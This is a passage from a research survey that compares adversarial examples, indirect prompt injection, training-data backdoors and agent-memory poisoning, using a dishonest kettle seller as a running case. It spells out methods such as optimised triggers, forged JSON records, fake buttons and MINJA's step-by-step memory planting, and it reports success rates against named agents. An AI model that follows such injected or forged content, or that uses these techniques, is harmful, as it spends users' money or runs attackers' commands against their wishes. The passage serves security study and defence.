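3. The model calculates its next action from everything in the context. Product descriptions are full of harmless commands, such as "do not overfill", so the model can't simply treat every command as an attack. It has to infer that this one is addressed to it and that the user did not write it.
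4. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, "add to basket" becomes more probable. The parser extracts the command and the browser clicks.
5. The sentence stays in the history and can influence the checkout as well. If the software saves it to the agent's memory, it may return in a later task.

A successful injection can even make the agent ignore the user's budget, which an altered photo could not do.

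How often injections succeed depends heavily on the model. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent handles simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat, and some of the data contains an attacker's text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's ready-made injections against four models in *IterInject*, with success rates from 11.6% on GLM-5.1 to 32.9% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Choi and colleagues measured 0.2% on GPT-5.2 in a modified version of the benchmark, which they credit to training that teaches models to separate instructions from data. However, both results come from fixed texts, and an attacker who can observe failures will revise the wording.

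Chen and colleagues tested how much revising the instruction helps an attack on Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. They ran the agent on the model MiniMax-M2.1 in a sandbox, with all permissions approved automatically. A plain instruction fully achieved one of nine goals, and revised versions fully achieved five. With the revised versions, the agent only partly completed the three goals that involved lasting changes to files.

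### Why the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a shop's search box pastes a customer's words straight into a query written in SQL, a language for querying databases. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by SQL commands can make the database run them, and perhaps reveal everyone's orders. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the customer's words separate from the query so the database never interprets them as commands.

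Variant B looks similar because the seller supplies data that the system treats as an instruction. Greshake and colleagues compare processing untrusted text with running arbitrary code. But David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). He worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect a similar fix.

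David C objects that a database engine processes instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can label some text as data, or train the model to give certain instructions priority, but in his view the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

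David C suggests thinking of a "confused deputy" instead, which is a component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The shopping agent, for instance, can spend the user's money, which the seller has no power to do. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and wants designers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

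This argument is about how current models work, and it does not prove that every future system will share the weakness. David C doesn't discuss adversarial examples, but the argument is relevant to whether prompt injection is one. An attacker can work out from the rules of SQL which strings a database will run, but has to find out by trial which wording shifts a language model's learned estimate far enough. The seller who alters his photo also has to work by trial.

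### Does an adversarial example need an algorithm?

One can argue in three steps that indirect prompt injections are adversarial examples:

1. Both attack a trained model through its input at the time of use.
2. Both solve the same problem, which is to choose an observation that makes a target action as probable as possible.
3. Attacks with the same objective and the same access belong together.

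Broad definitions of adversarial examples support the claim that they and indirect prompt injection are both attacks through the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, defines adversarial examples as inputs an adversary designs to cause errors in a machine-learning system. It sets no limit on the size of the change, and neither do Gilmer and colleagues. Greshake and colleagues also treat prompt injection as part of machine-learning security and robustness.

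However, they also point out that attacks on machine-learning models typically involve powerful algorithms, whereas an injection can be a plain sentence written by someone with little technical skill and almost no knowledge of the model. If an adversarial example has to come from optimisation, the seller's sentence isn't one.

It is hard to defend such a requirement. A seller who tries ten photos and keeps the one the agent likes best is already searching for an adversarial example, and the same holds if he tries ten sentences. Chen and colleagues show how gradually trial and error turns into an algorithm. Their method works like this:

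1. It starts with a seed, meaning a general way to disguise an instruction, such as presenting it as a step for recovering from an error. The initial seeds come from a large public competition in which people tried to attack agents.
2. It places the disguised instruction in data that the agent will read, and runs the agent.
3. A program checks the outcome and records whether the agent carried out the instruction fully, carried out part of it, detected the attack or ignored it. The program also describes what went wrong.
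4. A second language model reads this feedback together with all earlier attempts, and rewrites the text.
5. The process repeats until the attack succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The method uses no gradients. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on Qwen3.5-27B, using 120 cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent, in which the attacker wants the agent to do something harmful. The bare instruction never worked. Rewriting it without a seed succeeded in 18% of cases, using a seed without rewriting in 24%, and the full method in 69%. People had found the disguises and the program improved them, so it would be odd to classify the results by whether a person or a program made the final edits.

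### Misreading a picture and obeying a stranger

Chen and colleagues state the attacker's problem in a form that closely resembles a targeted attack on an image:

maximise Pr[ a ∈ {a₁, a₂, …, a_T} | oₜ = p ] over all texts p

Here p is the attacker's text, which the agent receives as its observation at step t. The attacker wants the agent to take action a, and a₁ to a_T are all the actions the agent takes during the task. The formula for an altered screenshot also maximised the probability of an action the attacker chose, given an observation the attacker influenced.

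This setup differs from a typical adversarial example in two ways. The text p replaces the whole content of a data source, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. The attacker also succeeds if the agent performs the action at any step, which gives several chances in a long task.

A critic can accept the formula and still argue that the two attacks cause different failures. The altered photo misleads the agent about which kettle is better, so it buys the wrong one while still trying to serve the user. With the injected sentence, the agent may read every word correctly but mistakenly follow the attacker's wishes instead of the user's. An agent that perceived every image correctly would be immune to the photo but could still obey the sentence.

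Pasquini and colleagues narrow this gap by describing injection as an attacker tricking the model into "misclassifying" data as instructions. In their account, the model makes a kind of perceptual mistake, since it assigns the wrong role to text much as it might assign the wrong label to a picture.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 attacks on Qwen3.5-27B to find out how injections work inside the model. Successful injections drew much more attention than failed ones in layers 31 to 47. When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the injected text in those layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks failed. Doing the same in earlier layers stopped 4, and in later layers 3. Raising attention to the injected text made 15 of 32 failed attacks succeed at the strongest setting. They conclude that injections hijack the model's instruction-following pathway, and that the model switches to compliance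 once attention crosses a threshold.

Attention also links injection to perturbed images, but this doesn't settle whether the failures are the same. Seip and Hein's altered product photos contained no command and worked by drawing attention. However, a model has to attend to text to use it, even to read a price. Blocking attention in the critical layers also left 19 of the 28 attacks working, and the experiment covers only one model. The result identifies part of the process, but it doesn't show that the model first sorts text into instructions and data and makes a mistake in doing so.

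A more basic limitation is that the formula has no term for error. If the seller cuts his price from £38 to £20, the agent also becomes more likely to buy his kettle, but nobody would call that an attack. Identifying an error requires a standard for what the agent should have done. For the photo, that standard is what the kettle is really like, and for the sentence, it is who had the right to give the agent orders. The two attacks can therefore solve the same mathematical problem but exploit different weaknesses.

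### When grouping by goal and access is useful

The last step in the argument is to group attacks that have the same objective and access. This makes sense for someone listing the threats to a shopping agent, because a dishonest seller can edit both the photo and the description and will choose whichever works better. A shop that screens descriptions for hidden commands but ignores photos addresses only one of these attacks.

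For someone trying to repair the agent, the cause of the failure matters more than how the attack reached it. JPEG compression greatly weakened the attack in Seip and Hein's photos, but it would not affect an instruction written in the description. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages, in turn, doesn't teach it to recognize a cheap kettle in a photo that someone has altered to make the kettle look expensive.

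On a broad definition, an indirect prompt injection is an adversarial example. The classification describes who can attack and how they get in, but findings about small pixel changes, and defences against them, may not apply to sentences.

### Evaluation without a perturbation budget

Measurement is one of the things that gets harder when researchers move from images to text. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare research on language models with the older work on small perturbations. They argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

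Jailbreaks are a clear example of attacks with an ill-defined goal. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the change to the image stays within a set limit. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, and an attack can fool that model too.

Prompt injections against agents are often easier to score, as Rando and colleagues acknowledge, because a program can check whether the agent sent an email it should not have sent. Their overview still lists defining success among the challenges for prompt injection too. The kettle example shows how the goal can become unclear. If the agent buys a £60 kettle against its user's wishes, something has plainly gone wrong. If it buys the seller's £38 kettle, it might have done so anyway. If the sentence also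 reads "an excellent choice for anyone who wants the best", people may disagree about whether it is an instruction or a sales pitch.

For injections, though, Rando and colleagues put most of the difficulty elsewhere:

- The attacker can write almost anything, in almost any place the agent reads. Researchers therefore have no standard small problem, comparable to a limit of 8/255 per pixel, on which to compare defences.
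- Searching for strong attacks is hard. Text changes in jumps, agents take many steps, and researchers often can't see the intermediate outputs. Most injections are still handwritten, so a defence may survive a test only because the test was weak.
- A meaningful test needs a realistic environment with working tools. AgentDojo can measure success precisely, but its environments are simulations, and adding tasks is expensive.
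- Companies change their systems without saying so, and another team may then be unable to repeat a result.

The results from Chen and colleagues show how a weak test can understate the risk of prompt injection. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ready-made injections succeeded in 32.9% of cases, an earlier automated method in 39.2%, and their own method in 47.8%. Testing with only the ready-made injections would have underestimated the risk by almost a third. On GLM-5.1, however, the earlier method did slightly better than theirs (18.2% against 17.5%), so even the better automated attacks don't reliably find the worst case.

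A perturbation budget also lets researchers assume that the correct answer stays the same. Researchers who study injections don't need a budget for this, because the agent was never supposed to obey the seller, so his command leaves the correct action unchanged however long it is. They therefore don't have to measure how close an attack is to some original text, but they still need another way to specify which attacks a defence has to withstand.

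Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that researchers always knew small perturbations were a simplification, and that in moving to unlimited attackers they may have started on the real problem. Rando and colleagues reply that the simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so progress on the harder one will be difficult to recognise. They see value in demonstrations of real vulnerabilities, but want scientific work to focus on narrower problems with formal definitions.

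### Four attacks that are hard to place

Variants A and B are easy to tell apart because A has altered pixels and no command, while B has a readable command and no optimised pattern. Other attacks combine these features differently.

| Attack | Readable command? | How the attacker makes it | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish around a command | Yes | Automatic optimisation | Whether the text is an instruction |
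| Image that changes the task | No | Automatic optimisation | What the user asked for |
| Visible pop-up | Yes | Design by hand, with some text from a language model | Whether the pop-up belongs to the task |
| False data in a trusted format | No | Imitation of the format | Where the data came from |

Pasquini and colleagues divide an injection into a payload, which states what the attacker wants, and an execution trigger, which gets the model to act on it. In a handwritten injection, the trigger is usually an order to disregard earlier instructions. Their method leaves the payload readable and optimises the trigger, using full access to an open model. One optimised trigger has 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after it, and makes no sense to a human reader.

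The ideal trigger would satisfy

output( task with trigger and payload in its data ) = output( payload alone )

for every task and every payload. The model would respond as if the attacker's order were the only thing it had received. The attacker does not need to know the user's task, and he can reuse one trigger with different orders. Pasquini and colleagues report triggers that were 200% to 500% more effective than existing ones in targeted attacks, and a success rate of about 95% on Llama 3, a model from 2024. They also built triggers that still work after software has split a document into pieces and retrieved only some of them.

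This attack is an adversarial example even on a narrow definition that requires optimisation, and it is a prompt injection because it delivers a command. It also supports the misclassification account. The trigger is gibberish and contains no sentence that the model could obey, so it must work by changing how the model treats the text beside it. Pasquini and colleagues found that effective triggers exploit the formatting tags that mark turns in a chat, along with brackets and comment signs from programming. Such marks often show a model where one kind of text ends and another begins, which may partly explain why the triggers work.

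**An image that changes the task.** Most image attacks change what the model sees but not the question it answers. If the user asks which kettle is better, the model still compares kettles. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that tries to make the model respond as if the user had asked something else. The attacker picks another prompt and another image, records the answer the model would give to them, and then searches for a small perturbation of the original image that makes the model give this answer to the user's unchanged prompt.

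Their search acts on the model's middle layers, which combine information from the picture and the prompt. To find the right layers, they trained a small classifier on each layer's internal state, then varied the prompt and looked for layers that reacted very little to a change of wording but strongly to a change of task. In one Vicuna-based model, these were layers 13 to 15.

The attack made models perform the chosen task in 66.36% of cases when the attacker did not have their weights, 49.09 percentage points more than the average of four earlier methods. But Yang, Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows both the original image and the user's exact prompt, whereas the kettle seller knows only the image. Their attack also targets models that answer questions about pictures. In a shopping agent, an altered photo would also have to survive the obstacles added by layout and software.

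The altered image contains no readable instruction, so the objection that injected agents merely obey a sentence doesn't apply here. The researchers call the attack a prompt injection because of its effect, as Wang, Bloch and colleagues do with WebInject, whose perturbed pages contain no text either. Other researchers use the term for the method of planting written commands. Some of the dispute about categories comes from these two uses of the term.

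Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, drew conspicuous pop-ups on an agent's screen. Each pop-up showed a phrase that echoed the user's request, an instruction to click, and a button label such as "OK". For agents that also read the page's text, they added a matching hidden description. They tested five models from 2024 on computer tasks in OSWorld, a desktop test environment, and web tasks in VisualWebArena.

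Averaged over the tests, the agents clicked the pop-ups in 86% of the steps in which one appeared. The researchers' software ignored the clicks, so they had no further consequences. The default attack assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. When a language model had to guess the request from the screen, the rate for agents that saw only screenshots fell from 93.3% to 53.9%. When the pop-up said only "click here", without giving its coordinates, the same agents clicked it 11.3% of the time, probably because they had trouble locating it. When the pop-up was labelled "advertisement" instead of "OK", the rate was still 66.5%.

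A person would notice these pop-ups and usually ignore them. Zhang, Yu and Yang argue that this hardly matters if the agent works with little or no supervision, which agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' view that invisibility matters only when the attacker needs it. It is also hard to tell whether an agent that clicks is obeying the pop-up or misreading the page. It may be following the pop-up's instruction, or it may treat the pop-up as a necessary part of the task because the text echoes the user's request. In the second case, the agent misreads the page but is still pursuing the user's task. The drop in clicks when the attacker guesses the request wrongly suggests that this misreading contributes to many of them.

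In variant C, the seller puts false data in a trusted format instead of giving the agent instructions. He writes part of his description to look like a record from the platform, with a price of £35 and an excellent rating. The agent still looks for the best kettle under £40, but it uses these figures.

Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They separate the agent's instructions I from trusted data T, such as an email's sender field, and untrusted data U, such as its body. The attacker adds his text A to the untrusted data. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of injection have these effects:

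instruction injection: LLM( I, T, U + A ) ≈ LLM( I + A, T, U )

data injection: LLM( I, T, U + A ) ≈ LLM( I, T + A, U )

In one case, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions, and in the other as if the text came from a trusted source. An ordinary lie has neither effect. If the description says "customers love this kettle", the agent can treat this as the seller's claim and discount it. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction between their attack and concurrent work in which applicants hide invented experience in their CVs.

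An attacker can pass off text as the platform's by imitating the delimiters, the characters that separate one record or field from the next. In conventional software, the imitation has to be exact. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on data in JSON, a common format that puts names and values in quotation marks. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, even though the software had marked the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary text. On GPT-5.2, the default attack worked in 41.8% of cases, and a version with dollar signs in place of quotation marks worked in 38.8%. Attacks that used incomplete records worked less often, in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases across the six models. The dollar-sign result is good evidence for David C's objection to the SQL comparison. No rule in JSON makes a dollar sign count as a quotation mark, so the models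 are estimating the structure from its general appearance.

Choi and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on commercial and open-source agents:

- **Web agents.** Many agents work from a summary of the page in which every element has a number. A review can contain a fake "read more" button with the number of the real "buy now" button. The agent tries to read more reviews and buys the product. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
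- **Coding agents, false author.** A comment on a public software project can appear to include a second comment by one of the project's maintainers. A user who asks for the maintainer's fix then gets the attacker's command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI were all vulnerable.
- **Coding agents, false history.** The description of a proposed code change can contain a fake record of the agent having already fetched harmless code. The same three agents approved the change without looking at the real code.

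The agents asked for the user's approval before running commands, but this gave little protection because the explanations they showed relied on the forged data. The web attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas because that browser agent gives page elements random identifiers, so the attacker couldn't predict which one belonged to the target button.

In full agent tasks with GPT-5.2, 49.1% of data injections succeeded, compared with the 0.2% for instruction injections mentioned earlier. The model's learned resistance to injected commands did not extend to forged records. Grouping both attacks in one category would hide the difference that matters most to anyone securing this agent.

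Choi and colleagues classify their attack as indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls the same outside content and wants the same kind of unauthorised action. It does not qualify under a definition that requires an instruction. Variant C uses text, as variant B does, but the agent's mistake is closer to the one in variant A, because the agent pursues the user's goal with a false picture of the facts. Sorting attacks by the agent's mistake is more useful for choosing a remedy than sorting them by medium. An agent that misjudges what something looks like needs better perception or a second source, one that misjudges who may give orders needs limits on whose instructions it follows, and one that misjudges where data came from needs a reliable record of its origin.

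### Reports from outside the laboratory

David C writes that people regularly report prompt injection attacks on systems that use generative AI, but he does not count the incidents or estimate the losses. His statement therefore shows that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often it does serious harm. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider.

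Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on real products. Greshake and colleagues attacked Bing Chat. Choi and colleagues attacked several current agents and told the companies that make them before publishing, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. These tests establish that the products were vulnerable, but they don't show whether malicious attackers have exploited them.

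The tests of perturbed images on production models and real shopping sites are also of this kind. None documents a criminal or dishonest seller using the technique.

People would probably report more injections than altered photos even if both attacks were equally dangerous. Anyone can write a sentence and try it on an agent, whereas altering a photo usually takes a surrogate model and some knowledge of machine learning. Injections are also easier to identify afterwards. If an agent buys the wrong kettle, an investigator can search its records and find the injected command in readable text. An altered photo looks like any other product photo, and the agent may explain its choice by praising the kettle's premium appearance, so the investigator could easily mistake the purchase for an ordinary error of judgement.

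## Data poisoning, backdoors and corrupted memory

An altered photo and an injected sentence both act on a model that has finished training. In variant E, the kettle seller acts earlier, by supplying training data that teaches the model to buy any product with a certain logo. In variant D, he plants a false record in the agent's memory. Researchers call both attacks poisoning, although only variant E changes the model.

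### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights θ until the loss on the training data D is as small as possible. An attacker who poisons the data adds a set of samples P to D, or alters samples that are already there, and has no control over what happens next. His problem is to

maximise G( θ(P) ) over all P in S, where θ(P) = the weights θ that minimise L(θ; D ∪ P)

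S is again the allowed set, for example any 250 web pages. G measures how well the trained model serves the attacker's goal, such as the probability that it buys his kettle. The developer solves the inner problem for θ without knowing that P is in the data.

θ is constant for an attacker who builds an adversarial example, so he can test a candidate photo by running the model once. A poisoner would have to train a whole model to test a candidate P exactly, and he rarely knows the rest of the data or the developer's settings. The two training attacks described below make their poisoned samples by a fixed recipe instead of searching through candidates.

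The harm also appears later, and on inputs that the attacker may never have touched. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack in which as few as 100 poisoned samples made a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the kettle seller did this to a rival's brand name, he would not need to do anything more once the agent was in use, because the rival's own listings contain the name.

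### Backdoors

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is in the input. If t is the trigger and a* the action the attacker wants, the poisoned model has to meet two conditions:

- for almost every input x, the model chooses a* when x contains t
- for inputs without t, it behaves like a model trained on clean data

The second condition makes backdoors hard to find, because a developer who tests the shopping agent on a thousand ordinary pages will see only normal behavior.

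The trigger arrives as part of an observation, so the second half of variant E looks much like variant A. In both, the seller changes a picture and the agent does what he wants. But in variant A he searches for a pattern the model already reacts to, while in variant E he picks the pattern first and training makes the model react to it.

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor of this kind in agents that operate phones, websites and desktop programs. They targeted visual grounding, the step that converts a description such as "the search button" into a position on the screen. A normal training sample has a screenshot, a description and the correct coordinates. To poison a sample, they put a small patch of random noise somewhere on the screenshot and replaced the correct coordinates with those of the patch. They left the description unchanged, so the model learned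 to point at the patch whatever it was asked to find.

The experiments poisoned 10% of the samples by default and tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2-VL. The table shows how often the model pointed at or clicked the trigger.

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model, locating elements | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Poisoned model, locating elements | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| After clean fine-tuning, phone tasks | 72.5–75.0% | 86.0–91.4% |
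| After clean fine-tuning, web tasks | 90.9–94.0% | 97.0–98.4% |
| With GPT-4o as planner, web tasks | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| With GPT-4o as planner, desktop tasks | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The first row shows that the patch has almost no effect on a normal model, so it isn't an adversarial example for that model. On screens without the trigger, the poisoned models located elements about as accurately as the unpoisoned ones (71.6% against 71.0% for the smaller model, and 78.7% against 79.0% for the larger).

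In the next two rows, a developer downloads the poisoned model and trains it further on clean data to build an agent. The backdoor largely survived this training. In the last two rows, an unpoisoned model plans each action and the poisoned one only finds the place to click, so the click can be wrong even when the plan is correct. The attack did worse on desktop tasks. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because those screenshots had a much higher resolution than the ones used in training.

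In the kettle seller's case, the patch would play the logo's role, and Ye and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide triggers in product covers. But they measured individual clicks rather than finished purchases, and the attacker needs a lot of influence over the training data. The version that altered only the model's vision component still succeeded almost 90% of the time with 5% of the samples poisoned. An outsider could hardly supply that many samples, but an attacker could have that much influence by publishing a dataset or a poisoned model for others to build on.

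Poisoning the vision component alone also made the backdoor last longer than poisoning the language component alone. To poison only one component, the researchers froze the other during training, which someone who only contributes data cannot do. The table therefore gives the results for poisoning the whole model.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Poisoning 5% of a large language model's training data would probably be impractical, since the data may run to hundreds of billions of tokens. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

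They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with a passage from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The goal was to make the models produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They also did extra runs with half and double the usual amount of data, and trained a model three times in each setup, for a total of 72 models.

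The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Controlling 0.1% of the same data would have taken about 260 million tokens, over 600 times as many.

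In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples used in training. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only if a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success.

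One plausible reason is that clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the planted association. Models are trained in batches, with one update to the weights per batch, and the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch. The researchers therefore suggest that the number of samples required may reflect how many separate updates a model needs to learn the behaviour.

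Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish. The study didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues leave backdoors that make agents take harmful actions to future work, so the figure shouldn't be read as the amount of poisoned data variant E would need.

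VisualTrap doesn't fill this gap, because Ye and colleagues varied the share of poisoned samples but not the amount of clean data. It is therefore unclear whether a far smaller share than their 5% would be enough in a larger dataset.

The kettle seller can easily write 250 pages. Getting a developer to train on them is harder, and Anthropic considers this the main obstacle for real attackers. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

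### Records that change no weights

With M as the agent's retrieval store or memory, and R(g, M) as the few records that the software fetches from it for task g, the agent chooses its action from

π( aₜ | g, hₜ, R(g, M) )

In variant D, an attacker changes the agent's memory, M, without changing its weights. The agent can then retrieve the planted record in every later task that resembles the one the attacker wrote it for.

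The early attacks targeted collections of documents. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker plants texts that lead the model to give a chosen answer to a chosen question. Each text has to resemble the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to agents that learn from stored examples of past tasks. Such an agent converts the user's request into a position in a numerical space and retrieves the examples closest to it. The attacker adds a few examples that contain a trigger phrase and a harmful action, and optimises the phrase so that any request containing it lands close to these examples and far from ordinary requests. The agent then retrieves the harmful examples for requests that contain the phrase and the usual ones for other requests.

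The researchers tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for medical records. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, 82% of requests with the trigger retrieved a harmful example, and 63% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the 63% figure better indicates how often the harm occurs. Performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%.

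Chen and colleagues call this a backdoor because it meets the same two conditions, even though nobody retrains the model. The attack is hard to carry out because the attacker needs to write directly to the store, for example by editing a Wikipedia page that feeds it. The user's request also has to contain the trigger, and someone who wants a kettle is unlikely to type the seller's optimised phrase.

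Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. Their attack, MINJA, needs only the access of an ordinary customer, provided that all customers' agents share one memory. To redirect buyers from product A to product B, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. He asks the agent for product A and adds an explanation of why it should look at product B instead.
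2. The agent follows the explanation. The software saves his request together with the agent's reasoning, which now contains a link from A to B.
3. He asks again with a shorter explanation. The agent retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example and repeats the link with less prompting.
4. He continues until the explanation is gone. The memory now holds plain requests for A that end with B.
5. Another customer asks for A. The software fetches these records because the requests are so similar, and the agent imitates them.

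The tests included a mock shop with 1.18 million real products. For each of nine pairs of products, the attacker made 15 requests among 50 from honest users. An agent based on GPT-4 then made the substitution the attacker wanted in 77.4% of later requests, and one based on GPT-4o did so in 98.9%. Both models are now old. The shopping agent stored only runs that had satisfied the user, but this is weak protection when the attacker is that user.

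Benign records sometimes made the attack less effective. In a test with hospital records, raising the number of benign queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. In the shop test, the rate stayed above 96%.

### From a web page into memory

The kettle seller may have neither access to the memory store nor a shared memory to exploit. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker in this position, who controls only outside content such as web pages, emails and documents. They don't assume shared memory because they consider that assumption too strong.

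They identify four ways such content gets into an agent's long-term memory. A text can contain an instruction to remember something. The developer may use the system prompt to instruct the agent to save anything relevant or important, which leaves the model to judge what qualifies. When a history grows too long, the software has the model summarize it, and the summary may go into memory. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable skill.

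The researchers tested six classes of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the attacker's content was in memory after the task. When it was, they opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent acted on the stored content. The "overall" rate is the product of these two success rates, which gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both steps.

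| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | Acted on, if written | Overall | Hermes: written | Acted on, if written | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 37% |
| An order that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until the summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 60% |
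| A false fact that seems worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27% |
| A false record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 4% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26% |
| An extra step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36% |

The false record of a past success is the closest to variant D, where the agent "remembers" that this user liked the seller's brand. The false record worked in about one in four attempts on Hermes and one in 27 on OpenClaw.

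Since both agents used the same model, the gap must come largely from the software around it. Hermes saves more freely and condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison.

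The separate rates show where an attack fails. On OpenClaw, an order to remember something was rarely saved but often followed once saved. The conditional version was saved in two thirds of cases but then mostly had no effect. The overall success rates for the two are almost the same, so they don't show this difference.

These figures come from one model, and the follow-up requests were chosen to match the planted record. In the email, chat and web-browsing cases, the agent received the attacker's text as a labelled block beside the user's request instead of finding it with a tool.

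Other studies use similar names for different measurements. Two of them report a "retrieval success rate", but the rates can't be compared. Dash and colleagues use the term for the share of written records that later change the agent's behaviour. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), uses it for the share of later sessions in which the software fetches poisoned content, whether or not the agent acts on it. The denominator includes sessions from runs in which nothing harmful was ever stored.

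### Is corrupted memory a kind of poisoning?

The main reason to call these attacks poisoning is their timing. The attacker acts once, and the harm comes in a later task, when the attacker's page may no longer exist. Dash and colleagues stress that an ordinary prompt injection works only when it is in the agent's input, whereas one successful write to memory is enough. They add that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored record came from, so the agent treats a stranger's claim as its own knowledge.

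The mathematics is similar too. Yang and colleagues describe memory with an update rule,

Mₜ = U( Mₜ₋₁, τₜ )

in which τₜ is everything that happened in session t and U is whatever the memory system does with it, such as extracting facts or merging notes. The attacker chooses part of τₜ, U determines what remains of it, and the effect appears in a later session. This is again a problem with two levels, with U in the place of training.

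However, a corrupted memory record does not change the model's weights. It has an effect only when the software puts it into the prompt, where the model may follow or ignore it like any other outside text. A second agent running the same model with a clean memory is unaffected. Dong and colleagues also point out that the usual methods for planting backdoors through training data do not carry over to memory records, because these serve as examples while the agent is in use.

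Corrupted memory and poisoned models also need different repairs. If an operator finds the false record and all its copies, deleting them ends the attack, but a poisoned model has no such record to delete. After Ye and colleagues poisoned the vision component, further training on clean data hardly weakened the backdoor, even with half as much data as in the original training.

Knowing who can carry out a memory poisoning attack doesn't settle how to classify it. Kim and colleagues group memory poisoning with model poisoning, as attacks by someone with access to the agent's internal components, and list indirect prompt injection separately. That grouping fits AgentPoison, whose attacker writes to the memory store, but not MINJA, which any customer could attempt, or the attacks by Dash and colleagues, which start with a web page or an email.

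"Memory poisoning" is a reasonable name if it refers to the attack's delayed and persistent effect, but it is misleading when people apply results from one kind of poisoning to the other. For instance, the training study's figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to memory, where Chen and colleagues report high success rates with a single planted example.

### How an injection turns into poisoning

The categories overlap most when one attack turns into another. In variant B, for example, the seller's description might say that this user always prefers the seller's brand. The effect ends with the task unless the software saves that claim as a preference. Variant B then becomes variant D, and the claim can affect later tasks even if the seller's listing doesn't appear in the search results.

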